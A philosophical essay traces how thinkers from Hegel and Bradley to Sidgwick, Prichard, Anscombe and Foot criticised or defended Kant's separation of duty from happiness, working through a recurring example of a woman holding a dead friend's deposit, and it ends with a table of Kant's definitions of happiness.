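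A Kantian should reply that the test applies to maxims, and maxims already have content. Marta, who holds her dead friend's money, is asking whether she can will her plan to profit by denying the deposit together with a world in which everyone does the same. Even if a world without deposits is possible, she can't, because her plan needs the practice that universal denial would destroy. Hegel almost concedes this when he says that once a content is given, applying the principle is simple.

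The reply works less well against someone who does not need the practice. An anarchist might accept deposits and keep them in order to destroy people's trust in deposits, and he would be glad if everyone did the same. To explain why this is wrong, Kant has to say that the anarchist uses the depositors merely as means. He is entitled to say this, but it relies on the worth of persons and not just on the absence of contradiction. So Hegel's charge is fair against the contradiction test taken alone, but not against the whole of Kant's ethics, which also includes a duty to promote other people's happiness.

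Even if the charge were entirely fair, it would not show that duty rests on happiness. Kant could use people's needs to work out what their duties are and still deny that those needs make the duties binding.

### Bradley against pleasure for pleasure's sake and duty for duty's sake

F. H. Bradley (1846–1924), whose first major book was *Ethical Studies* (1876), adopted much of Hegel's criticism but sought a view closer to Aristotle's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bradley's Moral Philosophy* classes his view as a kind of perfectionism, in which excellence consists in realizing human nature, and notes that he denied being a Hegelian.

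In the second essay of *Ethical Studies*, Bradley asks why anyone should be moral. If the question means "what will I get out of it?", he thinks it already assumes that virtue is good only as a means. Everyone has to stop asking "what for?" somewhere. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself, cannot say what pleasure is for. He therefore has no right, as Kant would have agreed, to insist that virtue must be for something.

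Bradley argued against pleasure as the goal of life on the ground that pleasures do not add up to anything a person can have. A boy sent into a room to fetch all the apples he can carry can finish the job and come out holding them, but a person who sets out to collect pleasures never holds them, because past pleasures are gone and there are always more to come. Bradley thought people who hunt for pleasure end up weary because they want satisfaction for themselves as a whole but look for it in a series of moments.

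This argument is weak as it stands. A family can sensibly plan the most enjoyable fortnight they can afford, though they will never have all fourteen days at once. In notes for a second edition, published in 1927, Bradley later granted that someone can aim at the greatest surplus of pleasure over whatever period they can foresee. He still objected that pleasure by itself leaves out most of what people want. He asked his readers to imagine a choice between a life of higher activities with more pain and a life of lower activities with more pleasure, and was sure that a decent person would choose the higher activities, for other people as well as for themselves.

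Bradley thinks duty for duty's sake fails for the opposite reason, because it gives people a universal law but nothing particular to do. Nobody can will mere lawfulness, just as nobody can paint colour in general without using a particular colour. Bradley also claimed that Kant's test gives absurd results. If everyone helped the poor, there would soon be no poor to help, so the maxim of helping them would abolish itself. This is a bad objection because a person who helps the poor wants them not to be poor, just as firefighters can hope for a world without fires without contradicting themselves.

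Bradley's account of choice connects these criticisms. When a woman hesitates between two jobs, she is aware of each job and of herself as someone who could take either. Willing requires both a self that stands above its desires and some definite thing to do. On this account, the hedonist and the believer in bare duty each mistake one of these parts for the whole. The hedonist keeps the particular satisfactions but loses the self they are supposed to satisfy, while the believer in bare duty keeps the self above its desires but gives it nothing to do.

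### Self-realization

Bradley's alternative is that the aim of life is self-realization. He admitted that he could not prove this without a system of metaphysics, which he said he did not have. He instead offers an argument meant to make it plausible.

1. Morality requires that I bring something about, and not merely that it should happen. So my own doing of it is part of the end.
2. People desire a thing only if they feel themselves affirmed in it. In that sense, what they want is always some state of themselves.
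3. A self is not a string of separate states. Most people's aims belong to wider aims, and these belong, more or less, to one way of living.
4. So what people want is to realize themselves as a whole.
5. Nobody can be a whole alone, because everyone is limited by other people. I can be one only as a member of a larger whole, such as a family or a community, whose life I know to be partly mine.

Bradley says that the end is self-realization, not the feeling of having achieved it, so it plainly isn't happiness in the psychological sense. But he kept the word. He thought an ordinary person who speaks of happiness means finding that the life they had at heart has become real, rather than a pleasure or a number of pleasures. That is recognizably eudaimonia, and Bradley thought almost any utilitarian could learn from Aristotle's *Ethics*. According to the Stanford entry, he also held that all moral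 duties are duties to oneself. So he is a eudaimonist of a sort, though the self he means is not the private self whose advantage Kant wanted to keep out of morality. A soldier's widow who brings up her children on very little may be realizing herself in Bradley's sense, despite what she has lost.

Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900), the Cambridge philosopher whose own book on ethics had come out two years earlier, reviewed *Ethical Studies*. According to a summary of the review, he found Bradley using the word "self" in three senses, first for a person's definite character, then for a whole that is the ultimate end, and then for a social being who has found "self-realization, duty, happiness in one" by performing a function in society. If the self is a person's actual character, a skilled forger realizes himself every time he forges a cheque. If it is an ideal whole, the argument from what people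 actually desire no longer supports the conclusion, because the forger does not desire that whole. If it is one's social role, whether self-realization is moral depends greatly on the society.

Bradley recognized this last difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that he rejected "my station and its duties", the title of one of his essays, as a complete account of morality, though readers long took it for his whole doctrine. In his view, society's demands on a person are obligations only if they are justified from an ideal standpoint. He also kept something like Kant's universality. Other people need not do what I do, but "if they were I, they must do as I have to do".

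The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1858–1918) offered an explanation of why the union of duty and happiness looks so attractive, in a 1903 essay translated in Yazaki's *Simmel's Sociology of Happiness and Moral* (2018). In a small, simple community like a Greek city, he argued, what strengthened the whole usually benefited each citizen, so Socrates could believe that virtue always brings happiness. In a large society individuals are further from the centre, and people often have one without the other. Simmel thought Kant was right about this, and that virtue and happiness are in principle as unrelated as hair colour and musical talent. Yazaki compared survey answers from Japan and South Korea and found that private circumstances affected people's happiness more strongly than public ones in Japan, with a smaller gap in South Korea. One pair of surveys is weak evidence for a theory of history.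 But if how much happiness people draw from public life varies from country to country, then, as Kant would have expected, Bradley cannot assume that a good citizen will be a satisfied one.

Kant could therefore accept a good deal of Bradley. He too thought that people who do their duty act as their true selves, since the law comes from their own reason. But he would ask how Bradley knows that the forger's self is the wrong one to realize. If Bradley relies on a decent person's moral convictions, then the moral law comes before self-realization, and "realize yourself" means little more than "become the person you ought to be". Kant had found the same circle in the principle of perfection. Bradley could reply that the forger's life fails by its own standard, because it depends on trust that he betrays and so cannot form a consistent whole. That may be true of many forgers, but it's not obviously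 true of one who is careful, fond of his family and forges only occasionally.

### Sidgwick's axiom of prudence

Sidgwick kept the ordinary view that happiness is a matter of feeling and that we learn from experience what produces it, but he denied Kant's conclusion that prudence therefore only gives advice. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he counted an axiom about one's own good on the whole among the few self-evident principles of conduct: "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now."

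Suppose that Marta adds up the good in her life by taking the good *g* that she would enjoy at each time *t*, giving it a weight *w*, and summing:

total = Σ *w*(*t*) × *g*(*t*)

Under Sidgwick's axiom, *w* must be the same for every time. Someone who can have a pleasure worth 5 today or one worth 8 next year is unreasonable if she takes the 5 because next year's pleasures count only half as much to her. It would be reasonable for her to take the 5 because she had only an even chance of getting the 8, since that chance is worth 4. Kant's man with gout therefore does not violate the axiom if he really doubts that his diet will bring him health. He violates it only if he prefers the brandy simply because he can have it now.

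The axiom does not specify what Marta should put in for *g*. Sidgwick argued separately that ultimate good is desirable feeling, by which he meant pleasurable feeling, and he spent much of the book on how hard it is to measure. People misremember past pleasures, and they judge food differently before and after dinner. He was as pessimistic about this as Kant, or nearly so, but these difficulties do not affect *w*.

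Kant did not separate the source of prudence's content from the source of its authority. He argued that because experience supplies the content, prudence can only advise. If Sidgwick is right, experience can supply all the content while reason alone supplies the demand that we take our future into account. This demand applies even to someone who happens not to care about her old age. It is not a hypothetical imperative in Kant's sense, because not caring does not release her from it. So the premise that happiness is empirical does not show that prudence ranks below duty, and Kant needs another argument for that.

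He might say that the axiom is only a rule of consistency for people who already want to be happy. Sidgwick would answer that a young man who doesn't care what happens to him at sixty is making a mistake.

### The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick also found it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. It follows that I ought to prefer the greater good of someone else to my own lesser good. Suppose keeping the dead friend's money would be worth 10 to Marta over her life, and returning it would be worth 15 to the friend's children. Benevolence then requires her to return it.

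But an egoist can reply that the difference between one person and another is real and fundamental. Marta will live only her own life, so she has a reason to care about it that she doesn't have to care about other people's, and on that view she ought to keep the money. This goes beyond the axiom of prudence, which does not itself require Marta to care only about her own good. Sidgwick did not see how to prove the egoist wrong, though he noticed that someone could ask the egoist why she should care about her future self more than about another person. He called the result the dualism of practical reason, in which two principles each seem reasonable but sometimes conflict, and there is no third to decide between them. He ended the first edition by saying that the attempt to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct was "foredoomed to inevitable failure", but later softened the wording.

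Sidgwick was drawn to Kant's universal law as a young man, but he came to think that it does not settle the matter, because an egoist can accept it. She can hold that everyone ought to put their own happiness first, even when that goes against her. Kant argued that nobody can will this, because anyone may need help one day. Sidgwick replied that a strong man who weighed the chances of life might easily decide that he would gain more from general selfishness than he would lose.

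The better Kantian answer is that the two principles do not have equal rank. Kant can allow that it is unreasonable to neglect one's future and still hold that prudence operates only within the limits of duty. A man whose prince orders him to give false evidence on pain of death knows that he ought to refuse. The danger gives him a reason to be afraid but does not permit him to lie. This seems to describe how most people think about such a case. Sidgwick could reply that this is only the conviction that the egoist rejects, and Kant does not have much to add, since he took the authority of the moral law as a fact of reason and did not try to derive it.

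Simmel also argued that happiness depends on luck and circumstance, while doing our duty is within our control. If morality were only an indirect way of becoming happy, our freedom would depend on whatever controls our happiness. He thought this was the real point of Kant's separation, though he criticized Kant for classing everything people want for non-moral reasons as happiness. His argument about freedom is a reason against reducing duty to prudence. It doesn't help much against Sidgwick, who reduced neither to the other, and it is hard to see why a principle should take priority because it is more within our control.

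### Schopenhauer and the back door

Sidgwick saw that the conflict between duty and self-interest would disappear if doing one's duty always turned out to be best for oneself. Kant had argued that we must believe something like this, because only God could make people happy in proportion to their virtue, as the highest good requires. Sidgwick wanted to know whether it was true. He could not see how needing a belief entitled him to hold it, and wrote that he could imagine himself holding one for that reason only in "a violent access of philosophic despair".

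Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) had already drawn a harsher conclusion in *On the Basis of Morality*, an essay he published in 1841 after the judges of a Danish prize had rejected it. He thought Kant's great merit was to have cleared ethics of the pursuit of happiness, but that he had done so more in appearance than in reality. Schopenhauer argued that the word "ought" makes sense only in relation to a threatened punishment or a promised reward. An unconditional "ought" is therefore a contradiction in terms, and Kant had kept the language of God's commandments after leaving out God. In Schopenhauer's view, the reward had to return, and it did so as the highest good, bringing self-interest back into Kant's ethics.

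The first half of this is weak. A robber's threat gives me a reason to hand over my wallet but not a duty to do so, so "ought" cannot refer only to threats and rewards.

Kant has a good reply to the second half. Hoping for a result is different from acting for the sake of it. A referee may hope that the better team wins, and may even regard that as the point of having fair referees, but she still has to penalise that team when it commits a foul. If she favoured it to bring about the result, she would no longer be refereeing fairly. A virtuous person can hope in the same way for a world in which good people are happy. Kant also held that an honest man who was convinced there was no God, and who expected no reward in this life or another, would be as bound by the moral law as anyone else.

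But another passage in the second *Critique* gives Schopenhauer a better case than the one he made. Kant says there that if the highest good were impossible, the moral law that commands us to promote it would be directed to imaginary ends and would itself be false. A law that was supposed to hold whatever happens would then depend on whether virtue and happiness can be brought together, though this wouldn't make virtuous people secretly selfish. Kant could avoid this by asking only that people bring the world as close to that state as they can, since nobody would have to guarantee the result. He would then have to give up the claim that morality requires us to believe in God.

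## The separation defended and attacked in the twentieth century

Kant and Sidgwick both wanted some assurance that people who do their duty will not end up worse off for it. H. A. Prichard (1871–1947), who taught philosophy at Oxford, argued in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912) that anyone who needs this assurance before accepting a duty has misunderstood what a duty is. Hurka notes in *Underivative Duty* (2014) that other philosophers of the period, from Sidgwick to A. C. Ewing, shared Prichard's most important views, but that Prichard often stated them most forcefully.

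### Prichard on wanting to and having to

Prichard thinks that thoughtful people sooner or later ask whether they really have to do their duties, or might simply try to have a good time, because duties are irksome and get in the way of what they want. They then want proof that they ought to do what they have always thought they ought to do. Marta, who is holding her dead friend's money, could easily ask for such a proof. Prichard argues that appealing to her own happiness cannot provide it.

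1. Marta asks why she ought to return the money when it will cost her something.
2. Someone convinces her that returning it will be to her advantage. It might lead to something she wants, as taking medicine leads to health. Or it might turn out to be something she would like doing for itself, as people like playing golf.
3. She then stops being reluctant.
4. But being willing to do something is different from being obliged to do it.
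5. So the answer gives her a motive without showing that she has a duty. In Prichard's words about keeping our engagements, "it only makes us want to keep them".

Prichard thought Kant had made the same point by distinguishing hypothetical from categorical imperatives, but had obscured it by calling the hypothetical ones imperatives. "If you want to stay healthy, eat moderately" describes a way to stay healthy and, on Prichard's view, is not a command.

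This argument does not depend on how Marta learns what is to her advantage. Whether she learns it from experience or from a philosopher's proof, she has only a reason to want to return the money. Prichard therefore separates duty from happiness without claiming that happiness is empirical, which counts against the dependence claim.

In his 1928 inaugural lecture, "Duty and Interest", reprinted in *Moral Writings* (2002), Prichard criticized Plato, Joseph Butler and T. H. Green for trying to link duty and interest. He argued that philosophers who look for a necessary connection between them end up having to say that people have no duties except to benefit themselves. As it stands this is too strong, because someone could believe that right actions always benefit the agent without believing that the benefit makes them right. Prichard's criticism applies only to someone who thinks that an action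 must benefit the agent in order to be right. According to Brown's *Glaucon's Challenge, Rational Egoism and Ordinary Morality* (2012), Prichard accused Plato of presupposing this.

### A eudaimonist's reply

Marta's philosopher holds that honesty is part of any life that goes well. Prichard's golf example applies to her view even though she does not recommend honesty as a means to something else. People play golf for its own sake, but someone who discovers that she would love golf has not discovered that she ought to play it.

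The philosopher should answer that living well differs from golf, because Marta may hate returning the money and still live better for having done it. Prichard misses this possibility because he moves in a single sentence from our "good" to our "advantage" and then to our "happiness", as though each word were only a clearer name for the same thing. If well-being is whatever makes a life go well, and not whatever a person would like, then the philosopher is telling Marta that keeping the money would be a mistake, which is more than making her want to return it.

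Prichard had a separate argument against basing duty on the goodness of the action itself. He says that when we call an action good in itself, we are judging its motive. If the person acted because she thought she ought to, we can see the goodness of her action only if we already understand that she had a duty. If she acted from a good desire, such as affection, she can't have had a duty to act from it, because we can choose what to do but not what moves us to do it. This argument is effective against someone who says that Marta ought to return the money because it would be a fine gesture. It is less effective against a follower of Aristotle, for whom acting well includes responding to the facts of the situation, such as whose money it is.

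Prichard can still ask the philosopher a difficult question. Is it just to return the money because doing so is part of Marta's good, or is it part of her good because it is just? If the first, the friend's children have a claim to the money only because of something about Marta's life, which seems the wrong way round. If the second, returning the money is just because of the deposit and the friend's trust, and Marta's good explains only why she does not really lose by returning it. A sensible eudaimonist will give the second answer, and so grant what Prichard cared about most, that the duty does not come from the benefit. But Prichard has not shown that it is a mistake to ask how justice fits into a good life.

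Prichard thought that we see our duties directly, and he did not think he could prove them in some better way. Once Marta has the relevant facts clearly in mind, she sees that she ought to return the money, just as anyone who knows what a three-sided figure is can see that it must have three angles. He explained disagreement about duties by saying that some people are less morally developed than others and that many overlook relevant facts. That must be true of some disagreements, but anyone can say it about an opponent. Prichard offers no way to tell who is right to say it, whereas Kant at least gave the man with the false promise a test to apply.

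### Scheler's attack on two of Kant's assumptions

Max Scheler (1874–1928) also refused to base duty on the pursuit of happiness, but he rejected most of Kant's reasons for doing so. He belonged to phenomenology, a movement in German philosophy that tried to describe exactly how things present themselves to us. In *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values*, published in parts between 1913 and 1916, he listed assumptions he thought Kant had never justified. These included the claims that only a formal principle can be a priori and that any ethics with content must in the end be hedonist. Kant relied on both in 1788 when he argued that every principle resting on a desired object is empirical and belongs to self-love.

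Scheler answered the assumption about form by arguing that "formal" is a relative term. The laws of logic are formal compared with arithmetic, because they apply to everything, whereas arithmetic is about numbers. Yet both are a priori, so a principle can have content without being empirical. Kant himself regarded arithmetic as a priori knowledge with content, but he thought that practical principles are different because an object can move the will only by promising pleasure. Scheler's case therefore depends mostly on what he says about hedonism.

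Scheler thought that people are drawn to what is valuable, and much less often to the pleasure it will give them. He distinguished a feeling that is only a state, such as an ache, from a feeling that is directed at something and reveals its value. A woman who admires her neighbour's courage feels that the courage is admirable, rather than noticing a pleasant sensation in herself. Scheler believed that feelings of this second kind also reveal how values rank. The agreeable comes lowest, followed by the values of life, such as health and vigour, then those of the mind, such as beauty, justice and knowledge, and finally the holy. One sign of a higher value is that people can share it without dividing it, as two visitors to a gallery can both enjoy a whole painting, whereas two hungry men have to cut a loaf in half.

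This would weaken Kant's objection that people who make happiness their principle will come into conflict, as Francis I and Charles V did over Milan. It would also protect something like Wolff's principle from Kant's 1788 criticism, since people could recognize an end as good before expecting to enjoy it.

Scheler also thought that Kant had an impoverished view of happiness because Kant treated all pleasant feelings as the same kind of thing. Scheler divided feelings into levels. A toothache is in the tooth, tiredness is in the whole body, and grief is about a loss. Bliss and despair are deeper than these and affect everything a person does. A person can have different feelings at different levels at once, so a woman in despair may enjoy her lunch. Scheler thought that people cannot bring about the deepest happiness by aiming at it. He concluded that it is not a reward for virtue either,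 since only a person who is happy at that level can will well.

The last claim is hard to believe. Most of us know people who are miserable and behave very well. Scheler could say that they are not in despair at the deepest level, but then we need some way other than their behavior to find out whether that is true. His ranking of values also has the same problem with disagreement as Prichard's view, because someone who does not see that beauty ranks above health can only look again. We also cannot decide what to do from a ranking alone, because even if knowledge is higher than food, a father with hungry children should not spend the housekeeping money on books.

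Even so, Scheler's position is useful evidence about the dependence claim. He thought we can know by insight, without counting happy and unhappy people, that goodness has an inner connection to the deepest happiness. But he still denied that anyone's happiness is the aim or ground of duty.

### Anscombe on the word "ought"

Prichard and Scheler disagreed about a great deal, but neither doubted that moral duty is real and intelligible. The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001) doubted both. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she argued that philosophers should stop doing moral philosophy until they had an adequate philosophy of psychology, and that they should give up the idea of a special moral "ought" altogether if they could.

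Anscombe's reason is partly historical. In its ordinary use, "ought" appears in remarks such as that a machine ought to be oiled, meaning that it runs badly without oil. She thinks Aristotle had no need of a special moral sense of the word. Christianity, which took its ethics from the Jewish law, taught people to think of wrongdoing as breaking God's law, and so "ought" came to mean something like "is bound by law". Later many people stopped believing in a divine lawgiver but kept the word and its solemn tone. Anscombe compares this to a society that abolishes criminal law and forgets it, but goes on using the word "criminal".

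Kant tried to keep the moral law without an external lawgiver by saying that the will gives the law to itself. Anscombe thought this as absurd as calling every reflective decision a vote that always goes 1–0, because a legislator must have superior power.

Anscombe's comparison of self-legislation to a vote of one is not quite fair to Kant. A man voting alone can pass any motion he likes, but he cannot make a false promise lawful by deciding in its favour. Kant's law is more like a rule of reasoning, which nobody enacted and which thinkers can still break. Anscombe considers a similar idea, that we might all be parties to an implicit contract simply through using language. She suspects that it would yield only formal principles, such as "what's sauce for the goose is sauce for the gander", and would not forbid murder. Hegel had made much the same complaint about Kant, and Kantians give both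 the same answer, that the maxims people test already have content.

The more original part of the article is about needing. A plant needs water, and that is a fact about the plant. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), as Anscombe imagines him, would say that it all depends on whether you want the plant to flourish. She replies that the plant's need is a fact whatever you want, and that your wants determine only whether the fact will influence you. Your wants are more closely tied to your own needs than to a plant's. You may fail to want a particular thing you think you need, but you could not go through life without ever wanting anything you think you need.

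Prichard assumes that an appeal to Marta's own good can show her only that she wants to return the money. But if human beings need to be just in the way that plants need water, Marta has a reason to return the money that does not come from a command and does not disappear when her inclinations change.

According to Anscombe, Plato and Aristotle argue roughly as follows. A man needs whatever makes him flourish as a man. Flourishing consists in having the virtues, and unjust actions tend to make him bad. So even if he does worse in inessential ways by refusing to act unjustly, injustice spoils his life in essentials. Anscombe did not claim to have shown that human beings need to be just. She saw "a huge gap" in this argument, which nobody could yet fill because it called for an account of human nature, human action, virtue and above all flourishing. She found it "a bit much to swallow" that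 a man who is in pain, hungry, poor and friendless is flourishing.

Anscombe adds that a Jew or a Christian does not need a distinct idea of flourishing. He can say that going against God's law cannot do him any good, and leave it to God to determine how he will benefit from keeping it. He is not relying on an analysis of happiness or on observation. Regan (2016), in *The 'Ought' of Flourishing in Elizabeth Anscombe's 'Modern Moral Philosophy'*, suggests reading the article as the work of a devout Catholic who is looking sceptically on behalf of people without a religion.

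Anscombe wanted an account of flourishing, but she was sure about some cases without one. She held that punishing someone for a crime he plainly did not commit is unjust whatever the consequences, and she refused to argue with anyone who thought in advance that it might be worth considering, because "he shows a corrupt mind". Here she is surprisingly close to Prichard, who also thought that some demands for a justification deserve no answer.

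*Human Flourishing* (1969) was one attempt to fill the gap Anscombe had identified. It drew on writers in psychiatry to explain what it is for individuals and communities to flourish. If we have to learn about flourishing from psychiatry, much of our knowledge of it is empirical, and Kant would say that it can yield only advice. This would trouble Anscombe less than it would trouble a Kantian, because she thought ethics could do without the idea of a moral law unless there was a God to make one. She also called for a philosophy of action, but Sandis (2020), in *Modern Moral Philosophy Before and After Anscombe*, argues that moral theory contained more of it before 1958 than it has since, partly because her article helped to create "virtue theory", which became yet another position within ethics.

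### MacIntyre on rules without an end

Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025) told a similar history in *After Virtue* (1981), and acknowledged that parts of his argument were "deeply indebted to and rather different from" Anscombe's, a remark that *G.E.M. Anscombe's "Modern Moral Philosophy"* quotes in comparing the two. He thought European morality had once had three elements: human nature before any moral education, human nature as it could be if it reached its end or *telos*, and a set of rules for getting from one to the other. Telling a greedy man to be generous made sense because generosity would help make him what a human being is meant to be.

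In MacIntyre's account, Protestant theology, modern science and the philosophers of the Enlightenment then got rid of the idea of a human end. That left the moral rules and human nature as it is. But the rules existed to correct that nature, so nobody could derive them from it. He thought this was why Hume, who based morality on the passions, and Kant, who based it on reason, were both bound to fail.

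Kant is one of MacIntyre's main examples. MacIntyre noted that Kant dismissed happiness as too vague and shifting to guide us, and argued that the test of universal law does not replace it as a guide, since trivial maxims such as always eating mussels on Mondays in March pass easily. He also thought Kant partly saw the problem. In the second *Critique*, Kant says we must hope for a world in which virtue finally brings happiness, and MacIntyre took this as an admission that morality makes no sense without an end to aim at.

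Kant's remark that the moral law would be false if the highest good were impossible gives MacIntyre some support. But MacIntyre's example of eating mussels on Mondays does little harm to Kant's position. Kant's test tells us which maxims we may act on, and nothing is wrong with acting on that one. The example would be a problem only if Kant had said that we have to act on every maxim that passes.

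MacIntyre's claim that moral rules lost their point is doubtful if it covers all of them. People who have never heard of a human *telos* can see why a society needs its members to keep their promises. He is more convincing about rules of character, such as those requiring chastity or humility, which are hard to explain to someone who has no idea what a person should become.

MacIntyre's own view of the human end was modest. In 1981 he rejected what he called Aristotle's "metaphysical biology", so he could not say that nature gives us our end. He looked instead to shared practices such as farming and chess, to the unity of a person's life as a story, and to traditions. He concluded provisionally that the good life for man is "the life spent in seeking for the good life for man". He thought that this search requires courage and honesty, whatever it finds. The formula describes the form of a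 good life and leaves nearly all of its content to experience. If the search does require honesty, Marta has a reason to return the deposit, but MacIntyre would have to show that keeping one untraceable deposit means she is searching badly.

### Von Wright on liking one's life

Shea (2010), in *Two Conceptions of the Structure of Happiness*, suggests that an objective account of the human good lost its central place in moral theory partly because Kant believed that happiness is a purely empirical concept, so that one cannot say what it is. In the second half of the twentieth century, some philosophers tried to say what it is by examining what we are saying about people when we call them happy. They treated what makes people happy as a question for experience.

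The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1916–2003) separates happiness from welfare, his word for a person's good, in *The Good of Man*, a chapter of his book *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). He connects happiness with pleasure and liking, and welfare with benefit and harm. He holds that we can say whether a man is happy without considering the causes or effects of his condition, but that we cannot say whether something is good for him without considering its causes and effects. Von Wright notes that the German for a person's good is *das Wohl*, the word Kant contrasted with the moral good.

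On von Wright's account, to call a man happy is to say that he likes his life as it is. Just as an apple tastes good because somebody likes the taste, a man's circumstances make him happy only if he likes them, so he is the supreme judge of whether he is happy. Suppose a sensible friend warns a reckless man that he will end up a wretch. If the man does become ill and poor but accepts this cheerfully, his friend was wrong, even if most people would be miserable in his place. Von Wright allows that people may lie about their happiness, even to themselves, but only if they admit the truth in their hearts.

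He defines welfare by an imaginary choice. Let *X* be something that a person does not have, and let *C* be everything she would have to go through to get it, together with everything that would follow from getting it. Let *C′* be everything bound up with continuing to go without it. Then *X* is good for her if, knowing all of this, she would prefer

*X* + *C* to not-*X* + *C′*.

The woman who is thinking of moving to the coast may want a house by the sea when she thinks only about the house. But if *C* includes damp lungs and long evenings without her friends, she may prefer to stay where she is, and then the house is bad for her. She can be wrong about her own good, even though only her preferences count, because she may not foresee everything in *C*. Kant had said that knowing our own good would take omniscience. Von Wright thought it might be humanly impossible to judge some of the choices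 that affect us most, and he understood why people say that only God knows what is good for us.

Full knowledge of causes leaves a difficulty because, as von Wright admits, preferences change and people come to regret what they once judged worthwhile. If the woman would choose the house at fifty but wish at seventy that she had not, his definition does not determine which preference counts. Kant raised the same difficulty when he said that we keep revising our idea of happiness.

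Von Wright claims to know without any survey that happiness is a relation between people and their lives, and that people are the final judges of their own happiness, though he does not claim to know who is happy. *G. H. von Wright's Connective Analysis of Goodness* distinguishes two levels in his method, describing concepts and moulding them. When he moulds a concept, he is proposing a way of using words, which a survey could not refute but people might reasonably decline.

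Von Wright was determined to keep moral judgement out of the word "happy". He thought that a man who wants a life of passive pleasure above all, and gets it, is happy, and that denying this would be a sign of "moralistic perversion".

### Kraut's deceived man

In 1979 the Aristotle scholar Richard Kraut discussed a case that challenges von Wright's claim. A man thinks that happiness is being loved and respected by his friends, and says that he would hate to have friends who only pretended. His friends do only pretend, but he never finds out. According to Grech's *Aristotle's Eudaimonia and Two Conceptions of Happiness* (2010), Kraut thinks that such a man is happy in a sense, but that we are reluctant to say he is leading a happy life.

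Kraut concludes that a person leads a happy life when he meets the standards he sets for himself. On this subjective conception, each person chooses his standards, but whether he meets them is a question of fact on which he can be mistaken. *Three Theories of Happiness* therefore distinguishes it from a purely psychological account. On an objective conception, the person does not choose the standard, and people are happy only if they come "reasonably close to living the best life they are capable of". When a man is deceived into thinking he meets his own standards, von Wright could describe the case about as well by saying that the man is happy but that the deception is bad for him, since he would not choose it if he knew.

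Kraut rejects Aristotle's version of the objective conception because he thinks it measures everyone against one narrow ideal, excellent reasoning. A severely disabled woman who is doing as well as she can would fall far short of it, and Kraut thinks it inhumane to tell her that she ought not to be happy with her life. Grech replies that Aristotle reserves misery for people who do hateful and vile things, so failing to be *eudaimon* does not by itself make her miserable. He adds that for Aristotle many lives besides the philosopher's are *eudaimon*, though to a lesser degree.

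The reply helps, but Kraut's objection was weak for another reason, since a judgement that would be cruel to say aloud can still be true. His better argument is that we do call children happy, along with many people who are not philosophers. He claims to know this without a survey, and it is a claim about what English speakers would say, which psychologists later tested.

### Foot's condemned resisters

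Philippa Foot (1920–2010), a friend of Anscombe's at Oxford, tried to fill the gap that Anscombe had found. Lewis, in *Philippa Foot*, interviewed her about her book *Natural Goodness* (2001). Foot starts from the way we judge living things by what their kind of life requires. An oak with shallow roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats its share without joining the hunt. Human beings need to be able to rely on one another's promises, so someone who breaks them whenever it suits him has a defect of will. He may benefit from this, as the wolf does. Foot therefore bases duty on what human beings in general need, not on the agent's own happiness. Kant would object that facts about human life are empirical and could not bind every rational being.

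She still wanted to know how virtue and happiness are related. She recalled a doctor who described a patient, perhaps after brain surgery, as perfectly happy all day long picking up leaves. No kind father would want that operation for his healthy child, so if happiness means the human good, it has to be more than contentment.

Foot's main example comes from letters that opponents of the Nazis wrote while awaiting execution. In one, a farm boy from the Sudetenland told his parents that he and a friend had refused to join the SS, and that they would rather die than have its deeds on their consciences. These men loved their families and longed to go home. In one sense, Foot says, they sacrificed their happiness. But they could have gone home only by doing something abominable, and she suggests that they would not have seen what they gained that way as happiness. In this sense happiness was not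 open to them, whatever they chose. She concludes that we can think of happiness as the human good in a way that makes it a priori impossible to combine with wickedness. Virtue does not guarantee happiness in this sense, since these men died.

Kant described a similar person in the second *Critique*, a man in great misfortune that he could have avoided by neglecting his duty. Knowing that he acted rightly comforts him, but Kant says that this comfort is not even the smallest part of happiness. Foot could agree about the comfort, because her claim is about the life that the resisters turned down.

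Critics object that Foot has built a moral judgement into the word "happiness". A man who did join the SS might have escaped punishment and lived contentedly to eighty-five among his grandchildren. He would have been happy in von Wright's sense, and he may well have met his own standards. Foot has to say that he lacked happiness in a deeper sense. But if she means only that he was wicked, then "no wicked person is happy" is true by definition, like "no bachelor is married", and he has no reason to care that he lacked this deeper happiness.

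Foot answers that we already think this way about benefit. If someone had helped a murderer to go on killing undetected, we would hesitate to say that he had done the murderer good. That is some evidence that "good for him" is not a morally neutral phrase. Yet it is just as natural to say that the helper did the murderer good and should not have. Foot relied on her own sense of the language. Even if most speakers agreed with her, that would show how they use the words, and she would still have to explain what the contented old man had reason to want but had missed.

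Her description of the resisters also depends on an order that Kant would have recognized. The farm boy could see no happiness in going home because he already saw that it would be monstrous to join the SS in order to do so. A recruit who saw nothing wrong with the SS would have had no such difficulty. So the loss of happiness follows from the wrongness of joining, even if it follows a priori.

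## What Kant meant by happiness, as interpreters have read him since 1983

Many of Kant's critics think his concept of happiness includes too little, but it is not obvious what it includes. He described happiness in several ways and never explained how they fit together. In *The concept of happiness in Kant's moral, legal and political philosophy*, Pinheiro Walla (2012) calls his definitions "different and apparently incompatible", and Vazquez allows that Kant may not have had a single conception.

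### Ruth and Tom

Ruth wanted to pay off the farm, see her two daughters through school and get the old orchard to bear fruit again, and she has done all three. But since an illness, nothing gives her any pleasure. She never cared much about enjoying herself, so she doesn't miss it, and its absence leaves her with no unsatisfied desire. Her brother Tom has lost his business and his marriage and badly wants both back, but a new medicine keeps him in a pleasant mood all day.

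Kant's descriptions all concern a whole life. If we apply them only to the present, they give different verdicts on Ruth and Tom.

| Kant's description of happiness | Where he gives it | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of all our inclinations | *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) | happy | not happy |
| Complete "well-being and contentment with one's condition" | Opening of the *Groundwork* (1785) | probably happy | not happy |
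| Awareness of agreeableness accompanying one's whole existence | *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Theorem II | not happy | happy while the medicine works |
| A state in which everything goes "according to his wish and will" | *Critique of Practical Reason*, on the highest good | happy | not happy |

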